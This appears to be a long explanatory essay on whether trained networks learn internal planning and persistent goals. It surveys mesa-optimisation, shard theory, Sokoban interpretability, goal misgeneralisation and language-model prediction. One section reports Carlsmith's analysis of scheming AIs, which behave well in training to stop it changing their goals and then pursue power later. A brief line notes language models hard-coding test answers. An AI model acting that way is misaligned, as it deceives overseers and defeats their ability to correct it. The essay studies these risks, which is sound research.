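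Hubinger and colleagues had used the examples of evolution and red doors to make much the same point, so they and Turner agreed that a trained system could pursue something other than its reward. They still disagreed about what was inside the system. Hubinger's group worried about a search with one objective, while Turner expected a collection of learned tendencies.

Turner also argues that mathematical guarantees about reinforcement learning don't carry over to realistic agents. Some algorithms provably find the best policy, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every situation. Suppose a system has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 point each, and a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the system never enters the maze, it never gets the 100 points, so training can't reinforce the behaviour that leads to them.

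This reasoning is less convincing for systems with a world model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise for reward. For example, if MuZero's model correctly predicted 100 points for the blueberry, its search would favour the maze even if the system had never eaten one. Turner's conclusion is therefore safest for systems such as OpenAI Five, which have no search programmed into them.

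On his website, TurnTrout, Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal. But language models are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably chooses to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting the reward. He says language models often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as hard-coding the expected answers, but he considers that a different behavior.

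Turner and Quintin Pope developed the broader account, which they called "shard theory". *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as learned influences on decisions, which form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this produces a "friendship shard" that affects decisions when friends are relevant. The same person could also have a shard for juice, which has more influence when a bottle of juice is on the table.

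Shard theory allows for planning. Its proponents describe shards as influencing a planner, and they expect strategic shards to gain influence over time because they can steer a person away from situations that trigger other shards. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may take a route home that avoids the sweet shop. Unlike a single learned optimiser, an agent made of shards has goals that depend on context. If a maze agent has separate shards for nearby coins and for the exit, it may plan well toward either one but switch goals when a coin comes into view.

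That difference in goal persistence is at least testable. But in late 2022, shard theory had neither a precise definition of a shard nor a method for finding one in a network, so almost any change of behaviour could count as one shard taking over from another. The theory also drew heavily on human learning, which may be a poor guide to what gradient descent does in an artificial network.

### The grandmaster with one second

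*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of a research training programme, questions whether learned search would look like search. Its example is a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster doesn't have time to explore a tree of possibilities and relies on heuristics instead, but many of those heuristics came from years of exploring such trees with more time. The grandmaster may therefore choose the move that a search would have found, without searching in that second.

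The post predicts something similar for networks with a fixed number of layers. Such a network computes its output in a limited number of steps, so it can't search longer when a problem is hard. If each layer did one step of tree search, a 50-layer network would do 50 steps, compared with the 800 simulations in AlphaZero's search. The network would probably do better to use its layers for good heuristics, perhaps with a few search-like operations. The post cites the strength of AlphaGo Zero's raw network as a sign of how well heuristics can work, but acknowledges that the network might be simulating moves in some way.

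A fixed-depth network can do many things in parallel within one layer, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine how much it can search. The post's argument is mainly about efficiency, and the post makes some testable predictions. One concerns the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. A standard program solves it by first finding the best value for every smaller weight limit. The post predicts that a trained network would use approximate rules instead of rediscovering this procedure. It also predicts that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would use different internal mechanisms to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although one tree search could handle both games.

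Readers disagreed in the comments. One expected that a network with enough layers would learn the standard knapsack procedure. Another pointed to a study by Garg and colleagues, in which a 12-layer network received a few examples of an unfamiliar function and predicted its outputs about as well as a small network trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. If the 12-layer network was running something like gradient descent internally, it would be a learned optimiser, but one for fitting functions rather than planning actions. A reply described the evidence as not very conclusive.

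*Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that its argument would need rethinking for architectures with more recurrence, where the network can apply the same computations repeatedly. It also acknowledges that a language model can do more complicated reasoning by writing it out over many words. Similarly, a chess grandmaster can search much further with an hour and a notebook than with one second, without necessarily becoming more skilled.

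### Why new situations might require a planner

*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* responds to people who expect heuristics to be enough. Its central example is a system that plays platform games. If jump height varies between levels, the system can test its jump at the start of each level and adjust its rules in a way that training has already fixed, which doesn't require planning.

In the next version of the example, the games combine their rules. On a level where the jump button also fires a weapon, the player has to avoid jumping near vases that mustn't be broken and avoid attacking under ceiling spikes. With 20 rules that can each be on or off, there are more than a million combinations, so the system can't learn a separate set of heuristics for each. The post argues that the system will need a general way to produce new heuristics, which requires some internal standard for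 which heuristics are good. At that point, the post calls the system an optimiser.

The rest of the story is more speculative. Trying out new heuristics in the game is risky, so the system learns to test them in an internal model of the level. It later plans by using the same model to compare sequences of actions. Because planning works better than the old heuristics in unfamiliar places, it gains influence and leads the system into more of those places. The post describes its story as highly speculative and likely to be wrong in the details.

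The step from many combinations to an inner objective is open to doubt, because rules can sometimes combine without anything supervising them. A rule against firing near vases and a rule that the jump action now fires could together prevent a jump near a vase, without a new heuristic. The argument holds only if such combinations fail often enough for gradient descent to build something more general, and how often they fail depends on the tasks and the network.

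Even a general system for producing heuristics need not have one lasting goal. It could plan internally but take a new goal on each level of a game, reading the goal from the screen and searching for a way to achieve it.

Some defenders of single-goal agents reply that sufficiently varied training would supply the goal too. Suppose a system learns to win boat races, and the designers keep changing the task. In some versions the race is in space, and in others the system has to design the boat or coach another pilot. A rule like "steer between the buoys" soon stops working. A system that works out what winning means in each version keeps earning rewards, so training should strengthen both its inventiveness and its focus on winning.

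A system's behaviour also affects what it learns from. If circling in a lagoon earns points early in training, the system may keep circling and rarely reach the finish, so it gets little experience of winning. Inventiveness can also help a system achieve whatever it already pursues, whether or not the designers intended it. More varied races might fix the circling problem, but only if the system explores enough to discover what they reward.

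Another counter-argument is that tasks with short-term feedback usually have a simpler solution than long-term planning. If a system in a maze gets a small reward for every step closer to the exit, it can learn to reduce its distance without planning a route. OpenAI Five got this kind of feedback from both its intermediate rewards and its learned value estimates. Gradient descent may stop at the simple solution, since a long-term planner would score no better until the simple solution began to fail.

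A planner could still have an advantage that doesn't show up in short-term scores. A long-term planner that can change how it thinks has a reason to preserve its ability to plan, while a system without long-term aims does not. This explains how long-term planning might last, but gradient descent would have to produce it first. Experiments could make the feedback sparser and the situations less familiar to measure how often short-term feedback leaves a simple solution available.

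### Goals that last longer than an episode

A planner's goal might have no time limit, like the rule "move toward the green square", and so extend well past the period covered by its training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He defines an "episode" as the period of real time whose events can affect the training updates.

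Carlsmith's main reason to expect longer-lasting goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A system that has five minutes to solve a math problem may learn to care about whether the problem gets solved. Making it indifferent to what happens after the five minutes would take extra work, and designers who want their systems to carry out long-term projects may not want that indifference.

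A system may also measure time in units such as clicks or words produced, which don't correspond neatly to the length of an episode. If it has learned to finish within 100 clicks, that limit doesn't determine how many hours or days it will look ahead outside training. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely.

He also gives reasons to doubt them. Training doesn't directly reward concern for later events, and it penalises such concern whenever it lowers the present score. Suppose that a system can collect 10 gold coins now or give them up for 100 coins after the episode ends. If it wants as many coins as possible over all time, it will wait and receive no reward, and training will then make it less likely to wait. If no episode offers this choice, a system that wants coins now and one that wants coins forever will act the same way and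 receive the same score.

Designers can therefore offer the choice on purpose. Carlsmith thinks this could remove many long-term goals, as long as the system doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A system that does understand might take the 10 coins to keep training from changing its goal, and then collect many more coins later.

That strategy could itself lead to long-term goals, because a system that follows it will score well in training. But gradient descent would have to reach such a goal through small changes that each improve the score. If a system is curious about what it can learn in the next hour, extending its curiosity to two hours probably won't make it start protecting its goal from training. Carlsmith compares this to making a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in the hope of making him care about the far future. He doesn't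 rule out that small changes could produce such a goal, since people also have poor intuitions about whether small steps could produce something like an eye.

By 2023, no experiment had settled whether trained systems' goals have time limits. Another argument, based on counting possible goals, was meant to work without such evidence. Many different long-term goals, such as acquiring gold coins or knowledge of the universe, would give a system that understands its training a reason to behave well during it. There are far fewer ways to want only what the designers intended. If every goal compatible with good training behaviour is about equally likely, the system will probably end up with a long-term goal that nobody chose.

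Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in early 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. A network might be trained to answer a yes-or-no question about strings of ten binary digits, using 1,000 of the 1,024 possible strings. The remaining 24 allow about 16.8 million combinations of answers, only one of which is entirely correct. If training picked evenly among these combinations, networks would do no better than chance on new strings. Networks often do much better than that, so training must strongly favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

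This objection works against a simple count of possible goals. A defender could instead count settings of the weights, since some behaviours correspond to many more settings than others, and argue that a large share of settings produce long-term goals. The argument would then depend on the size of that share in real networks. To estimate it, researchers would first have needed a reliable way to tell whether a trained network had a goal and, if so, what it was.

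## What small reinforcement-learning agents turned out to learn, 2019 to 2026

The clearest evidence that gradient descent can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. Researchers usually use a 10×10 grid with walls round the edge, four boxes and four targets, and the player has to get every box onto a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull one, so a box in a corner is stuck for good and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. If there is no free target along that wall, the level is lost, although the player may not run into trouble until many moves later. A greedy rule, such as pushing the nearest box to the nearest target, can therefore fail even when every push looks like progress.

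In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network was "model-free", meaning they didn't give it a simulator of the game or train it to predict the next position. They didn't give it a hand-coded search algorithm either.

The network, called DRC, stores a list of numbers for each square of the grid. It updates each square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using the same rule everywhere on the grid. In the best version, three layers of this kind run one after another, and the network runs the whole stack three times before each move. If $i_t$ is the processed picture of the grid, $s_{t-1}$ is the memory left over from the previous move, and $f$ is one pass through the stack, the new memory is

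$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The network turns the result into move probabilities and an estimate of future return. Because the memory carries over, a computation can continue from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues compared DRC with other networks on levels that none of them had trained on:

| Network | Planning procedure built into its structure | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
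|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep image network) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Forward simulation | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid layout | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

I2A, ATreeC and VIN each had the outline of a planning procedure built in, and training filled in the details. All three solved fewer levels than the plain convolutional network. This fits Sutton's view that general methods win as computation grows, but the comparison comes from DRC's own designers, and I2A's originally reported score was 90%. On an easier task, finding a route through a grid of obstacles, VIN's built-in structure helped at first. VIN solved 80% of grids after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC. After ten million steps, DRC was slightly ahead, at 99% to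 97%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behaviour, asking whether it coped with new levels, learned from little data, and solved more levels when it had extra time to think. Researchers give the network extra time by repeatedly showing it the first picture of a level and ignoring the moves it chooses. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten showings raise the solve rate by 4.7%. An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reports the same gain for six extra steps and a slight drop beyond 16.

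The gain from the extra time is only suggestive evidence of internal planning. A fixed table of reflexes would not benefit from more time, but a network could benefit without planning if its heuristics need several updates to combine information from distant parts of the grid.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

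They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They labeled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and separately with the direction in which the agent would next move onto it. The label was "never" if the event didn't happen again in that episode. They then trained a probe, a simple weighted sum, to read each label from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. The probe had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a route by itself.

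These probes did far better than similar ones given the raw picture, though the comparison favours them a little because the raw-picture probes were given only the square itself or its immediate neighbours. The result shows that the network had brought information from elsewhere on the board to that square, which a network using good heuristics might also do.

Reading the probe at every square gives a map of arrows, which shift as the network computes. On one level, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be impossible, then switched to a longer one. On other levels, the arrows grew forward from a box, backward from a target, or in several places at once. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by editing the network's activity to insert different plans.

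Bush's group ran these edits on 200 handmade levels, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, whose own 2024 tests used difficult levels from the standard set. Suppose that $h$ is the network's activity at a square and $p$ holds the probe's weights for "up". The probe reads "up" more strongly as $p \cdot h$ increases. The smallest edit that brings this reading up to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

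Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when the researchers required only one of the three alternative directions to work and excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box. Editing the agent's own planned path worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the easier standard, so the agent seems to act mostly on its plan for the boxes. That plan extends far ahead. The probe correctly read at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, while half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer.

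These experiments also provide a little evidence that the agent's goals persist. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The targets stayed in view, so this doesn't show whether the agent would keep pursuing a goal it could no longer see.

### Pacing to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, but training would not necessarily remove this behavior, because finishing a level earns 10. Six extra steps reduce the reward by 0.6, so they are worth taking if they raise the chance of finishing by more than about six percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because an agent that doesn't finish keeps losing 0.1 per step until time runs out.

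Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the 13,702 cycles they examined began within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the plan read by the probe was less accurate than at the same point in other episodes (a score of 51% versus 68%). The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 otherwise. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of the level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles.

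They also trained new agents that had the option of standing still, at a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same. Most of the circling therefore seems to serve as a pause. These agents learned when to stop and think, whereas the designers of AlphaZero set a rule for it by fixing the number of simulations.

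In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues still doubted that the network was searching. They couldn't find a stored value for each competing plan, and the levels on which the network needed more thinking time weren't generally those on which A* had to expand more states. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refined one plan instead of generating several and choosing the best.

### How a path grows and a bad branch disappears

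The group didn't use probes in its 2025 paper, because individual parts of the network turned out to be readable. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that store parts of paths. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

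The simplified example below has a box at the top left and a target, T, at the bottom right. The arrows show the highest values in the path channels, starting on the box's square.

```
start           next            joined

→  .  .  .      →  →  .  ↓      →  →  →  ↓
.  .  .  ↓      .  .  .  ↓      .  .  .  ↓
.  .  .  T      .  .  .  T      .  .  .  T
```

The network first detects the box and the target, and activates path channels next to them. It then extends the paths using kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how each square's value depends on its neighbours. One kernel passes "right" activity from a square to the next square on the right, so the path from the box grows. Another passes "down" activity upward from the square above the target, so a second path grows backward and eventually meets the first. Weaker kernels pass activity between directions, which lets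 a path turn when it can't go straight.

The kernels contain some of the information that a programmer put into the `push` operator in STRIPS, such as the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Negative values at walls keep the network from adding impossible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned world model, although the training objective did not require one.

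In an open room, pushing the box down and then right works as well as pushing it right and then down. The network starts to build both paths, but channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the path with slightly higher values soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. Separate long-term channels, which store moves more than about ten steps ahead, are not suppressed in this way, so the network can use them to store the fact that a second box will later cross the same square in another direction.

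The same kernels can undo a path. In one example, the path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn left. It continued up because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, then turned at a wall and hit a second wall, which produced a negative value. The kernels carried that value back along the path square by square until the activity at the junction weakened. The left turn then became stronger, and the path that followed it joined the path from the box.

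The researchers tested this account by changing the negative values near the wall to positive ones. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a negative value seemed about to erase part of a path. Making the value positive preserved the path 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

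Backtracking of this kind is much stronger evidence of internal planning than a high score or a probe. The network represents moves it hasn't made, extends them according to what a push would do, drops those that lead nowhere, and acts on the rest. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels. In the main network, the suppression between directions appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

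Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network does search, but its objective is harder to find. Targets start positive activity and walls start negative activity, and the path channels work somewhat like estimates of value. These channels don't encode path length, even though the agent is penalised for every step. The network usually takes short paths because they join up sooner.

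The researchers separated length from timing by starting the network with two partial paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. So whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on how explicitly it has to represent the objective. It meets the definition if preferences built into the speed and strength of the kernels are enough.

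The network's internal planning also failed on long enough levels, even ones that needed no new kind of reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues built simple but long zigzag levels and replaced the network's output stage so that it could act on larger grids. The network solved levels up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, however much thinking time it had. Path activity fades as it travels, and the network had trained only on 10×10 grids. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25, but a larger multiplier could leave it stuck on a bad path, unable to backtrack.

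### What the architecture contributed

The researchers didn't program the search, but the architecture they chose, DRC, made this sort of search easy to learn. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and its update rule passes information between neighbouring squares, so a path can spread across the grid almost automatically. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that other networks may learn something different.

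The repeated passes aren't essential, though. The 2024 paper reports that a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, contains a plan that affects its behaviour. Guez and colleagues also tried a network with nine separate layers, each used once. It learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the standard version. A single layer repeated nine times did worse. Looping a routine may make search easier to learn, in line with the simplicity argument from 2019, but in this game a network could apparently use more layers instead.

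In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger player, looks a few moves ahead internally. Taufeeque and colleagues mention this among several similar findings. Like language models, Leela's network is a transformer, and it computes a move in a fixed number of layers. Looking a few moves ahead fits the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that such a network would combine good heuristics with a few search-like operations.

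Leela learned much as AlphaZero did, by imitating the results of a hand-coded tree search, so its look-ahead may be a compressed version of a procedure that people designed. DRC had no search to imitate, which makes it better evidence on whether reward alone can produce a planner.

An ordinary recurrent network gave a much weaker result. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained one to survive in ForageWorld, a 96×96 world with food, water and predators. Food patches run out and slowly refill, and the agent sees only a 9×11 area around itself. After each death it starts in a new world, so it has to explore and remember.

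Trained agents first looped out from the starting point and back until they had covered most of the world, then moved fairly directly between known food patches. Agents without memory did much worse. When choosing a patch to revisit, the agents favoured those they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met predators. This is good evidence that the agents were competent at tasks lasting thousands of steps.

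The evidence of planning is that the researchers could use a decoder to predict the agent's position from the network's activity, better than chance, 50 to 100 steps ahead. But they had also trained the network to output the agent's current position relative to the start. When they removed this objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agent did worse in large worlds but not in small ones. Reward alone had apparently not produced a representation of position that the decoder could use.

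Even with the extra objective, a decoder might predict an agent's future position without the agent having planned it. The agents often returned to the start, so a decoder could use an agent's distance from the start to predict that it would tend to come back. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared their decoder with a baseline that used average movement, which doesn't rule this out. Their evidence also comes from reading the network's activity, whereas the Sokoban researchers changed the activity and observed the effects.

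Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) suggest that planning is useful but not required in ForageWorld. That might be why planning is harder to find there than in Sokoban, where one careless push can make a level impossible. But the ForageWorld and Sokoban projects differ in network, task and method, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

DRC's goal was always to put boxes on targets. Other experiments changed the environment so that the intended goal no longer coincided with something the agent could have learned instead.

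The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in a 2022 study, the agent often ignored the coin and carried on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues an outcome its designers didn't intend. The CoinRun result is a real version of Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment about red doors.

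The CoinRun agent stayed competent and kept heading for the same place, but reflexes for moving right and jumping over obstacles could have produced this behaviour as easily as planning could.

A related experiment trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues studied the network in 2023. According to *Searching for Goals*, a blog post on a similar experiment, they traced the failure to an internal feature that was imperfectly correlated with the real goal, and changing that feature changed where the agent went. Something inside the network was therefore guiding the agent to a place, but it could have been a fairly direct reflex, such as "move toward whatever this feature marks", without any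 comparison of routes.

*Searching for Goals* looked for a more general mechanism that would let researchers insert a new goal and have the agent reason its way to it. It used a transformer with about 5 million weights that had learned to play Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-like game with a long series of achievements. Probes trained on the network's activity could predict which intermediate goal the agent was pursuing, but probes given only the game's current state did just as well. For example, if the agent has the materials for a tool, the next step may be obvious from the game's state. Using the first set of probes to edit the network's activity didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

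Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. They then copied the most-changed weights back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy's performance on the new task.

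The post interprets this as a set of partly retargetable reflexes, without long-range reasoning that could be aimed at a new goal. The relevant weights seemed to be tied to particular goals such as gathering coal, so the experiment may only have strengthened tendencies the agent already had, which would fit shard theory. The failure to find a general goal isn't conclusive, because linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. But the agent could complete long sequences of tasks, and the search found no sign that a single planner directed them.

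### Predicting preferences from the history of training

If a trained agent has goals that nobody wrote down, it would help to predict them from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this for agents in 8×8 mazes. They trained each agent in one or two stages. In each stage, the agent had to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and the second stage used a different object from the first.

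Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. The agents' preferences were largely consistent, though training gave them no reason to be. The researchers fitted one score per object to an agent's choices on some of the pairs, and those scores predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

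Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. When both goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model, which they call latent policy gradients. The model gives an object the value $\phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}$, where $\phi$ lists the object's features, $\mathbf{w}$ holds a learned weight for each feature, and $S$ describes how easily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others. Without distracting objects, a completed stage of training changes $\mathbf{w}$ approximately as follows:

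$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The constant $\tau^{-1}$ is the value that the goal reaches by the end of the stage. For example, suppose it is 2, and the network learns all features equally easily and never confuses them. The agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
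|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After the red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The second stage only has to raise the red ring's value from 1 to 2, because the agent already values red. This increase is split equally between the weights on "red" and "ring", so the red cross also becomes more attractive. If both objects appear in the same maze, the model predicts that the agent will choose the red cross, its old goal, in about 62% of the runs in which it reaches either one. Training on the ring alone would have given "ring" a weight of 1 instead of 0.5.

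The full model uses 57 fitted numbers to describe 298 agents, some of which trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it could still predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, although it mattered a lot in some cases. All the agents used one type of network in one type of maze, and each training history had only one random starting point.

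The agents kept steering toward familiar features in new mazes and after a change of reward, which is a form of goal persistence. These preferences don't show that an agent would return to its goal after an interruption within an episode, and a reflex that moves toward crosses could produce them without internal planning. A programmer could replace a goal in STRIPS completely by changing one statement, but in these agents a new goal was partly added to the old one. The agent's performance on its current task wouldn't reveal what remained of the old goal.

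## Language models as text predictors and the loops written to make them act, 2020 to 2024

The agents in Sokoban and the mazes learned from rewards. Language models such as GPT-3 learned mainly from text that people had already written. Training cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, gradient descent lowers the loss

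$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 90% adds 0.11.

This sum has no term for outcomes in the world. In reinforcement learning, an action changes what happens next, but a language model trains on text that is already complete, so its prediction can't change the token that follows. If the text records a chess game in which White blunders on move 20, the loss doesn't reward a win for either side, and it is lower when the model predicts the blunder than when it predicts the winning move.

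### Predicting people who have goals

Writers usually have goals, and so do the people they write about. A model can predict text better if it can infer those goals. Suppose a chess player has two plausible moves, and her earlier moves suggest an attack that makes one of them 90% likely. A model that misses the attack and gives each move 50% has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that recognises the attack can reach 0.33. Training favours any mechanism that helps the network make such inferences. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network trained to predict people might need some way to plan.

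*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus on the forum LessWrong, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a chess player's hand moves, but they have no aim of winning. Likewise, a language model can produce the words of a character who is scheming for a promotion without itself aiming for one. Janus calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. If this is right, the goal belongs to the character and persists only as long as the text continues to portray that character.

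This view is persuasive for a model trained only to predict text, but it doesn't explain how the network computes a character's next move. Predicting a strong chess player's moves may require internal planning, even if the network would plan equally well for the opponent. The view also fits less well after reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely regardless of who might have written them.

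Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues turned prediction into a method of control in 2021. Their Decision Transformer learns from records of past behaviour, written as a sequence of returns, states and actions:

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots \qquad \text{where } \hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the total reward that the recorded agent collected from step $t$ onward. To use the trained model, a programmer enters a high return at the start, and the model predicts the action that would come next in a record with that return. The program carries out the action, subtracts any reward from the requested return, and repeats.

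One test of the Decision Transformer was a grid world with a key in the first room and a door in the third, where the only reward came from reaching the door with the key. After training on 10,000 random walks, the model succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a model that imitated all the walks. It solved this credit assignment problem without the step-by-step value estimates of temporal-difference learning. But a model that imitated only the successful walks reached 95.1%, so the requested return may have served mainly to select which behaviour to copy.

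A model that predicts what successful agents did can also fail to choose the action with the best average result. Suppose that one button always gives 1 point, while another gives 2 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a return of 2 involves the second button. If the programmer requests 2 points, the model will press that button and earn 0.2 points on average, when the first button would have earned it 1. A planner with a model of the buttons would compare the averages and press the first.

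### The one hard token in an easy graph

Even if good prediction sometimes requires foresight, gradient descent may not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple task to show how this can happen. They called its graph a path-star because several separate paths, or arms, lead out from one central node. For example:

```
      → 2 → 9 → 4
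5     → 7 → 1 → 8
      → 3 → 6 → 0
```

The model receives the nine connections in random order, along with the start, 5, and the goal, 8. It has to write the path 5, 7, 1, 8. The labels and the order of the connections change in every example, so the model can't memorise the answer.

Standard training uses "teacher forcing", in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have guessed wrong. It therefore gets these problems to learn from:

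| Correct path so far | Next token | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Trace back from 8 to 1, then from 1 to 7 |
| 5, 7 | 1 | Find the connection that starts at 7 |
| 5, 7, 1 | 8 | Find the connection that starts at 1 |

Only the first choice requires foresight, because the training input then shows which arm is right and each later node takes just one look-up. Once the network has learned the look-up, it guesses the first node and looks up the rest, which gets 78% of the tokens right but completes only 33% of the paths.

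Bachmann and Nagarajan found this pattern in transformers and in Mamba, a different type of network. After training on 200,000 examples, the models followed the correct path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random. When the researchers started a model on a random arm, it usually followed that arm to the end, even if the arm didn't lead to the goal. They named this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

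On the path-star graph, the model hasn't learned how to make the first choice at all, which is a different problem from small errors building up. If a model has a 1% chance of error per token, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but software that checks its work might catch the errors and let it try again. On the path-star graph, a checker could reject wrong arms until the model guessed the right one, which would take about three attempts here. But with ten such three-way choices in a row, the chance of guessing them all would be 1 in 59,049.

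The first node is hard to learn because the network must get several steps right before it gets any benefit. Suppose that tracing an arm takes five steps, with ten possible routines for each. There are 100,000 combinations, and if a single wrong routine spoils the answer, the first token gives almost no information about which routine to fix. With feedback on each step, the network could find each routine separately, in at most 50 tries overall. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a general version of this result under assumptions about how the learner searches.

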